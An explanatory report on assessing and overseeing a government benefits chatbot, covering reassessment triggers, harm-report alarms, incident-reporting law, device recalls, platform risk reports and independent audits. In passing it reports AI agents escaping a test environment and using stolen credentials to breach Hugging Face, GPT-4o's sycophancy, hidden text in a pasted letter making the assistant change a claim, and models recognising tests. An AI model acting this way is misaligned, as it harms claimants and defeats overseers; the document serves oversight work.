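| 1. Can the assistant read, write or set off anything new? | Yes. It can write to the claims database, and payments follow from what it writes. |
| 2. Does it keep or combine information in a new way? | Yes. It remembers health, income and family details from earlier conversations. |
| 3. Will new groups of people use it, depend on it or feel its effects? | Yes. A wrong entry can now reduce the payment of a partner who has never used it. |
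| 4. Does the change weaken a safeguard, or an assumption behind a low rating? | Yes. The assessment rated wrong answers partly on the basis that they could not alter a claim. |
| 5. Could a mistake do more damage or be harder to undo? | Yes. A household could lose a month's income or get a debt. |
| 6. Has any failure rate in the saved tests passed its limit? | Don't know. The saved tests include no changes to claims. |

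If every answer is no, the engineer logs the change and releases it. If the answer to question 4, 5 or 6 is yes, the team must reassess the hazards concerned before release. New tools, memory and new groups of users always require reassessment, however good the test results are, because they can create hazards that nobody has listed. For these changes, the team must update the system description and search for hazards again. If the underlying model is new, the team must also run all the saved tests, even if the provider presents it as a routine upgrade.

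This update needs the most thorough reassessment. The official who accepted the residual risk at launch has to decide again whether to accept it, and the new functions stay off until then.

Delivering the functions in monthly instalments would make no difference, because the form compares each instalment with the baseline. If the agency has reassessed and approved an earlier instalment, that version becomes the new baseline for the hazards the team examined, but the old tests remain in use.

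The team can answer question 4 only if it has recorded what each low rating depends on. For example, an engineer who adds a retry function needs to see that automated fraud was rated low on the assumption that the assistant is unreliable. The team should also list every safeguard that depends on the prompt, and preferably move the important ones into separate software.

For question 6, the team has to set the limits before it sees the results. In the earlier example, the assistant wrongly records 0.1% of changes at the baseline, and five small updates raise this to about 0.25%. The table shows how often two possible rules would trigger an alarm in this example.

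| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 errors in 3,000 tests | 3% | 62% |
| At least 20 errors in 12,000 tests | 2% | 98% |

The smaller test would miss the increase more than a third of the time. The larger one is worth the extra work for stopped payments, at least every few months, while the smaller one may be enough for wrong opening hours. These percentages assume that the tests are independent and that the grader catches every error. If the agency runs the test after every update, false alarms will accumulate, so it should repeat the test before it stops a release.

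Finally, the agency should set a date by which reassessment is due, whatever the forms show. Even when nobody at the agency proposes a change, claimants find new uses for the assistant, fraudsters share tips and researchers develop better tests. Twelve months would be reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions. Once it can change claims, six months is safer, at least for the first two years. Reports of harm should trigger an earlier reassessment.

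None of this works if the agency learns of changes too late. CERRE notes that the AI Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications, and apparently does not directly require a third party to inform the original provider. The agency's contract should therefore require notice of any new model, tool, prompt or setting, for example 30 days in advance, and a version number that changes whenever one of them does. Some providers will refuse because they update one product for all their customers. The agency could then ask to stay on the old version for a month, or run its saved tests every night to detect unannounced changes.

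### Too many triggers or too few

An agency that reassesses too often will soon produce bad assessments. If the provider makes 200 changes a year and each one requires a 40-hour reassessment, the agency needs 8,000 hours of work a year, or about five full-time staff. A manager who has only one person for the job will probably accept an old assessment with a new date.

Screening takes much less time. At 15 minutes per form, 200 changes take 50 hours. If 12 of them need an average of 80 hours of further work, the total is 1,010 hours, about an eighth of the original figure. This reduction depends on people answering the forms honestly, so the owner should pick a few forms with only "no" answers each month and check them in detail.

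CERRE argues that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems, and wants the definition to exclude routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that its members are not responsible for the content. Companies like these would bear much of the cost of a broad definition. The argument is still sound when the improvement is a safety fix. When an update adds a new capability, a delay may be what claimants need, as users of the eating disorders chatbot Tessa might have.

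A partial reassessment avoids much of the work of a full one. CERRE cites the EU's Blue Guide on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. The Code of Practice also lets developers keep the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If the agency fully examined 12 subjects at launch, and the update affects five of them and adds four, it has nine to examine. Briefly reviewing the list of 60 subjects takes 30 hours and fully examining the nine takes 360, for a total of 390. Fully examining all 16 would bring the total to 670.

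The team may wrongly treat a part as unaffected just because nobody has changed it, as Boeing did with the MCAS sensor. For every part it carries over, the team should write down why the change cannot affect that part, and what the changed part now depends on.

Some fixes cannot wait even for a partial reassessment. If the assistant is making 250 wrong changes to claims a month, it will make about 175 more during a three-week review of the fix. The NRC allows for such cases in another rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), which lets American nuclear operators depart from their licence in an emergency when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and a licensed senior operator approves.

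The agency could let two named managers approve an emergency change on the same day if it only switches something off, restricts it or restores an earlier version. They would record the reason at once and have the full form checked within five working days. This check is needed because even a restriction can hurt people. If the managers stop the assistant from changing claims, a claimant who tells it about a new job may believe that the agency knows, and end up with a debt. The managers would need to put a clear notice in the chat and send those reports to caseworkers.

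If the review is late, the software should not automatically return to the version that caused the emergency. The senior official should decide whether to keep the restriction or close the service. The agency should count how often managers use this route. If they use it for one change in ten, either the ordinary review is too slow or people are using this route to avoid it.

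## Learning from the system in use

The assistant can start to hurt claimants without being changed, and screening every change will not catch this. A new benefit rule, for example, may send thousands of people to the assistant with a question it handles badly. The agency can correct this only if the people who maintain the assessment learn of the harm and revise the entry that turned out to be wrong.

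### From a complaint back to the assessment

The claimant who gave up her Saturday shifts phones the helpline because her payment has not arrived. If the adviser only corrected her record and closed the case, she would get her money, but the estimate in the risk assessment would stay the same and the same error would affect the next claimant.

The adviser should instead mark the case as involving the assistant and send it to a named reviewer the same day. The reviewer first checks whether others are in danger, for instance by searching for everyone the assistant has recently recorded as no longer working. Then the reviewer looks for the hazard in the log.

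- If no entry describes it, the assessment has failed on coverage. The team adds the hazard and searches for similar ones.
- If the harm is more frequent or more severe than the entry says, the assessment has failed on accuracy. The team makes a new estimate, and the official who accepted the residual risk decides again.
- If the entry describes the assistant as it used to be, the assessment is out of date. The team corrects the description and rechecks every rating that relied on it.

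Complaints are only one of the signals the agency can collect.

| Signal | Who reads it | What it tends to miss | Example of a finding, and the entry it reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and helpline calls | Complaints team, daily | People who don't know that the assistant made a mistake | Claimants confirmed a figure they had not understood: the confirmation screen as a safeguard |
| Corrected records, successful appeals and back payments | Head of payments, weekly | Errors that nobody contests | Caseworkers reverse more than 250 changes a month: the estimate for wrong changes |
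| Sampled conversations | Caseworkers, weekly | Rare errors, and whatever happens after the chat | Claimants paste in letters from other departments: the list of uses |
| Outside researchers and welfare advisers | Owner of the assessment, on arrival | People they never meet | Hidden text in a pasted letter makes the assistant change a claim: the safeguards on the claims database |
| Incident databases | Head of security, monthly | Harms that make no news | Another agency's chatbot reveals an address: the assistant's memory |

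Most of these methods would miss the widower who never claims because the system gave him last year's income limit. He believes the answer, so he doesn't complain, and because he never claims, there is no decision for a caseworker to reverse and his case won't appear in an incident database. The agency's best chance of finding the error is for a caseworker who knows the current limit to read his conversation.

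### A weekly alarm for harm reports

Suppose the agency normally receives four reports of harm a week. The number varies by chance, and a week with seven or more is nothing unusual. To decide when a high count deserves an investigation, the team can use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when reports arrive independently at a steady average rate:

P(k reports) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

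The chance of ten or more reports in a week is 0.8%, so an alarm set at ten would sound falsely about once in 123 weeks. If the true rate doubles to eight a week, that chance rises to 28%, and the alarm would sound after about three and a half weeks on average.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms at 4 a week | Average wait if the rate rises to 6 | Average wait if the rate rises to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
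| 8 reports | Once in 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 reports | Once in 123 weeks | 12 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 12 reports | Once in 21 years | 50 weeks | 9 weeks |

Ten reports is a sensible threshold here because the agency can handle a needless investigation about every two years. This threshold is slow to detect smaller increases, so the team could add a second alarm at 25 reports in a four-week period. It would give a false alarm about once every 180 weeks and detect a rise from four to six reports a week in about nine weeks on average.

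Most people who suffer harm don't report it. If the agency hears about one harmful conversation in 20, four reports a week mean 80 harmful conversations. When the rate doubles, there are 80 more every week, or about 280 more by the time the alarm sounds. For the worst harms, the agency should therefore act on a single credible report instead of waiting for the count to rise. If it receives a credible report that the assistant revealed an address to a violent former partner, it should reopen the entry on memory the same day.

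The share of harmed claimants who report the problem, put here at one in 20, is hard to measure. If all 80 harmful conversations are among the roughly 46,000 a week in which the assistant changes a claim, caseworkers would have to check about 12,000 of those 46,000 to find 20 harmful ones. If one of those 20 claimants had reported the problem, the best estimate would be one in 20, but the 95% confidence interval would run from one in 790 to one in four. Four reports could then mean anywhere from 16 to more than 3,000 harmful conversations.

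Starting from errors the agency has already found takes less work. If caseworkers have corrected 200 wrong changes and ten of those claimants had also complained, the range for the share who complain narrows to between one in 11 and one in 41. This method probably overstates how many people complain, because a complaint is often the reason a caseworker looks at the record.

Reporting habits also change. Adding a "report a problem" button to the chat could double the number of reports, and closing telephone lines could halve it, with no change in the amount of harm. The team should record such changes next to the weekly counts. It should not raise the level it treats as normal just because reports have increased, or a lasting rise in harm will soon look normal.

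A lack of error reports after a repair can also be misleading. If one type of error usually produces one report a week, there is a 37% chance of a week without reports even if the repair did nothing. The chance of three such weeks in a row is 5%.

### Duties to monitor and to report

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to consider the results in its risk management. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. The table compares the Act's reporting rules with those of the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53, both of which apply to developers of the most advanced models.

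| Rules | Reportable incidents | Recipient | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Code of Practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure |
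| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or injuries after a developer loses control of a model | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act obliges developers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports and requires signatories to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved. It also suggests ways to find problems, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. SB 53 has no comparable duty to look for everyday harms.

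Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, a provider can send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. So before the agency's managers restore an earlier version of the assistant in an emergency, they should save the faulty one with its prompt, settings and logs, and the provider should notify the regulator if the incident is reportable.

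The start date of these duties is not entirely clear. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in another chapter. But the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without them a provider can hardly know what to report. The more natural reading is that reporting starts when those rules take effect, in December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

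The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim of the duty to report serious incidents as giving regulators early warning of harmful patterns. For a benefits system, that warning might come late. A payment that stops for three weeks is probably not a serious incident in the legal sense unless someone falls seriously ill as a result or the error breaches a law that protects fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. The assistant could stop hundreds of payments without causing a reportable incident, so the agency needs its own way to detect these errors, whatever the law requires.

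### What recalls of medical devices show

Medicine has some of the few systematic figures on how often defects in AI products are discovered after an official review. Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. Under this route, the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not have to test it on patients first.

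*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty.

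The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers, but Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached broadly similar totals from public records. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, they found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
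|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The link between recalls and missing clinical studies became much weaker once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, though the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Whether the device included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but 2.1% of stand-alone software, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI.

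A recall shows that a device had a defect, at launch or later, and that somebody noticed, but not that a clinical study would have found it. A device that has not been recalled may still be unsafe, because detecting a defect depends on how much the device is used. If a program misreads one scan in 50,000, hospitals that run it on a million scans will see about 20 errors, while a clinic that runs it on 10,000 will probably see none. Differences in use could help explain why listed companies made 53.2% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 91.8% of recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, but larger sales would also give more people the chance to notice a fault. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a company that fixes a dangerous error without announcing it looks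 safer than one that issues a recall.

The early timing of recalls is also partly an artifact of when the study was done. A 2024 study can capture only early recalls of a device cleared in 2023, because any later ones have not happened yet. Even with a correction for this, an estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, compared with a further 3.1% over the next two years. This gives the benefits agency reason to read more conversations than usual in the months after it switches on a new function.

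Ren and colleagues also checked whether manufacturers more often recalled devices that had safety reports. They searched an American database of adverse events and the notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but only 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. This difference supports monitoring, but it may overstate how well the reports predict recalls, because the European notices announce corrective actions and some may describe the recall itself. Those 22 devices are also about half of all the recalled ones, and anyone who watched only these two sources would have had no warning about them.

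### Meta's and TikTok's yearly risk reports

A company can collect enormous amounts of data about harm and still leave its assessment much the same from year to year. This is the core of the European Commission's preliminary finding on Meta of 3 December 2026, which concerned scam advertisements, a risk that stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission concluded that Meta had failed to learn from experience. For example, the company had not put in place adequate measures against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and it gave users poor tools for reporting them.

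Much of the evidence came from outside Meta, including complaints forwarded by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The European consumer organisation BEUC had also sent in material, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*. The Commission wants Meta and banks to exchange warnings about suspicious content. This makes sense because a bank may learn that a customer has lost money while Meta knows only that the customer clicked.

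Meta "firmly" rejects the findings. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. The risk to users depends on how much Meta missed, which these figures don't measure. Removals can rise because detection has improved or because scammers are posting more.

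The finding against TikTok concerns a similar mismatch between a hazard and the data used to rate it. TikTok's "For You" feed shows users more of what they have watched or liked. On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how this leads people into "rabbit holes", long series of videos on subjects such as sadness or weight loss. Each video may be harmless and within the rules, but watching hundreds can damage a vulnerable person's mental health.

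TikTok's 2025 report mentioned the risk of repeated exposure to similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok grouped this risk with excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and gave the whole category a single residual rating of "Medium". As evidence, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes spreads out similar videos that do not break the rules, so counting removals does not measure whether that safeguard works. TikTok also does not state in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

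The Commission's investigators tested the feed themselves, analysing about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot tailor their systems to them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge who is right. Both companies can still contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

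The benefits agency could make TikTok's mistake by giving "errors in claims" one rating and supporting it with the number of complaints its staff resolve within five days. That number would improve if the complaints team hired more people, even while the assistant stopped more payments. Each entry in the hazard log should therefore name a measure that would get worse if that hazard did. For wrong changes to claims, this could be the share of a random sample of the assistant's changes that caseworkers find wrong.

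Comparing users with and without a safeguard would be even more informative, but it requires withholding the safeguard from some of them. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok withheld changes meant to reduce repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users, including a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. The agency could reasonably test two designs of the confirmation screen against each other, but it should not switch the screen off for a tenth of claimants to measure how many lose their payments.

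### Foresight or fast response

If experienced teams overlook common hazards and companies misread their own data, one could argue that assessment before launch is largely wasted money. The argument is that nobody can foresee what millions of people will do with a general-purpose system, so an organisation should launch early, watch closely and repair quickly. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, but the company began to withdraw the update within three days.

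*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the premise some support. It describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly where a model's abilities depend on prompts, tools and other systems. It also says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This second point weakens the argument, because it means part of the poor record comes from not trying, as when X left Grok out of its reports.

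Fixing a system quickly also does little about harms that nobody can undo. X restricted Grok's image editing within about two weeks of the surge, but it could not delete the pictures that people had already saved. If the assistant gives a woman's address to a man she has fled, she will still have to move even if the agency repairs the software within an hour.

Monitoring also requires a list of what to watch for. Staff who read conversations will not recognise last year's income limit as an error unless someone has told them to check it. To respond to an error within a day, the agency must already have a way to switch off changes to claims, a saved version to return to, and records that show which claimants were affected.

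The balance between foresight and response should therefore differ from hazard to hazard.

| Hazard | Would the agency hear of it? | Can it undo the harm? | Where to spend first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | Yes, within days | Mostly | Fast correction |
| Wrongly stopped payment | Often, after the next payment date | It can repay the money, but not reverse an eviction | Confirmation screen, and emergency payments within a day |
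| Last year's income limit | Hardly ever | Only if it finds the person and the rules allow a late claim | Tests before launch, then sampled conversations |
| Address revealed to a violent former partner | Perhaps only after an attack | No | Keeping addresses out of the assistant's memory and replies |

The argument for response is strongest for hazards nobody has listed. To find these, the agency could give a caseworker 50 random conversations a week, with no checklist, and ask only whether anything in them could leave the claimant worse off. This review will rarely find a one-in-10,000 error, but it can reveal a common use the team never considered, such as claimants asking the assistant whether they should leave their job.

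## Setting up independent review

The caseworker who reads those 50 conversations works for the agency, and so do the people who rate its hazards. A review is independent when the assessed organisation does not control who the reviewers are, what they are paid or what they conclude. Calling a reviewer independent does not ensure this. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case and signed it off without having read the reports.

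### Six separate choices

Anyone who sets up a review has to settle six questions. An organisation that keeps control of even one answer can often undo the benefit of the rest.

- Who selects the reviewer? If the benefits agency can choose among five firms, each firm knows that a harsh report may cost it the next contract.
- Who pays, and how much? A fee that covers two days of work will buy a review of the documents, because testing takes weeks.
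- What may the reviewer see and test? Someone who receives only the hazard log can check that every entry has a rating, but not that the ratings are right.
- Who sets the questions? If the agency asks only about data security, nobody will look at stopped payments.
- Who may publish? The agency can leave an unwelcome report in a drawer unless the reviewer has the right to release it.
- What follows from a bad finding? If nothing does, managers can accept the criticism politely and launch anyway.

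The best evidence on selection and pay comes from factories in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney emissions. The scheme had seemingly strict safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

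Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system, and the others got new rules:

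- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

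Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, so they could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but in the re-checks 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of these readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a false reading makes a plant look legal without being suspiciously low. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

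Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some false reporting continued at plants under the new rules, where 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new scheme. This is encouraging, because some psychologists had argued that auditors closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial even when they try.

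Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

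The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change mattered, although the comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. And an auditor who receives a generous fee but faces no re-checks can keep the money, skip the measurements and take a bribe.

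### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI company hires its own auditor, as employers in New York City do for their hiring tools. Some rules against it are weaker than those that failed in Gujarat. The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform keep the same auditor for up to ten years in a row, compared with three years for a Gujarat plant. AI audits could also use random assignment, a central fund and re-checks. But the experiment took place in one Indian state, a limitation noted in the paper, and AI differs from pollution in at least three ways that matter here.

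The first difference is measurement. Two laboratories that test the same wastewater should get nearly the same number, so a large gap points to carelessness or fraud. Some findings about the benefits assistant are like this. If the reviewer checks 3,000 changes to claims and reports no errors, a second team can re-check 600 of them. When the true error rate is 1%, the second team would find six errors on average and would almost certainly notice that something was wrong. At 0.1%, it would find none more than half the time:

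0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Re-checks can therefore expose a reviewer who did not do the work, but not one who was slightly too generous. They are even less useful for checking whether the agency has listed the right hazards. The two hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotics produced very different lists, though nobody suspected either team of cheating. Paying reviewers according to their agreement with a second team makes sense for error counts, but for hazards it would encourage them to list only the obvious ones.

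Access also differs, because the engineering colleges could turn up at a factory and take a sample, whereas an AI company controls the model, logs and accounts that a reviewer needs. A reviewer can run an unannounced test only with standing access, and even then the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Finally, the audits in Gujarat went to a regulator that punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the study, so plants had reason to clean up once it received accurate readings. An accurate report on an AI system may change little if no one has the power or the will to act on it.

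### Who checks under the present rules

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | What the reviewer can examine | Who sets the questions | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | No outside reviewer | Nothing, because the provider checks itself | Legislators | A declaration of conformity | The provider must fix the system before selling it |
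| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and products | Provider, from a list of approved bodies | Documents, quality management and, if necessary, the model | Legislators and standards bodies | A declaration, without the report | No certificate, so no sale |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Relevant data, premises and answers from staff | Legislators | The audit report, without confidential parts | The platform must act on recommendations or explain why not |
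| EU Code of Practice | Developer selects | The model, for each systemic risk | Developer and evaluator, within the Code | A summary, where necessary | The developer must consider it; the AI Office can step in |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The Institute | What the Institute publishes | The Institute cannot stop a release |

In all three EU schemes that use outside reviewers, the company under review chooses them. Under the AI Act, a company may not apply to two approved bodies at once, and a body that refuses to approve a company's quality management must tell the others. But the company can still apply first to the body it expects to be most lenient.

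Self-assessment is the rule for most high-risk systems. It is inexpensive, and the provider's engineers know the system and need no security clearance. It works reasonably well where a mistake soon becomes obvious and expensive for the provider. It is less suited to the benefits agency, where the claimant bears most of the cost of a wrongly stopped payment.

The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act cover the platforms' risk assessments, among other duties. The platform pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. However, they did not stop X from leaving Grok out of its risk reports, and the audits had not led TikTok and Meta to correct the weaknesses that the European Commission alleges in theirs. An auditor may have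 criticised some of this, and TikTok and Meta contest the Commission's findings.

One likely reason is that the auditor has to judge whether a platform assessed its risks "diligently", and the law sets no numerical threshold for that. Auditors can more easily confirm that a procedure exists and that staff followed it. A platform also gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an auditor short of time may well adopt them. TikTok, for example, cited the number of videos removed as evidence on "rabbit holes", and an auditor who used that benchmark would repeat the platform's mistake.

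The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators for the most capable models, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception reflects a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard. The AI Office could weaken that incentive by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and asking developers which of them they approached.

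### Outside reviewers at the frontier companies

Much of the outside examination of leading models is voluntary, and it has been useful. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. A later report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development raised concern about AI systems that build their successors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The public would know much less about either subject if the companies had not cooperated.

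A company can also narrow this access, because it is voluntary. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced a pilot programme with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their staff can use some internal models, study some training processes and speak to some employees. Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages.

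OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The restriction on conversations is the more serious limit, because employees know which tests the company skipped, and reviewers cannot request documents they don't know exist.

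OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some limits. A reviewer with full access could leak the model's weights or an unpublished training method, and rivals or foreign governments would pay well for either. OpenAI can manage most of this danger without hiding the evidence by having reviewers work on its premises and computers, as it arranges for its assessors, and leave with only their notes.

Publication is harder, because OpenAI removes confidential information from the assessors' findings before they are published. A company can honestly believe that an embarrassing detail is a trade secret. A better rule would let the company propose cuts but leave the final decision to a regulator or an agreed arbitrator. The reviewer should always be free to say publicly whether the cuts changed the overall picture.

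### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or connect the dismissals with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers both sides.

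The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email. The researchers' joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and says senior managers and board members knew about this work. All three deny leaking information to the press.

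Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more confidential information, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if they don't know what conduct led to it. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the METR investigation while it was under way, and they ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would help whichever side is right, because employees would know in advance what they can safely tell a reviewer, and the company could point to the exact rule that someone had broken.

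### How much a review can show

A customer who hears that outsiders have reviewed a model does not know whether the reviewers spent a week sending it questions or six months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

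Such labels would help the benefits agency choose a model and discourage companies from advertising a shallow review as a deep one. But even a thorough auditor may be influenced by wanting the client's next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the auditor's independence as a separate requirement and has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay for the audit, and on the alternatives.

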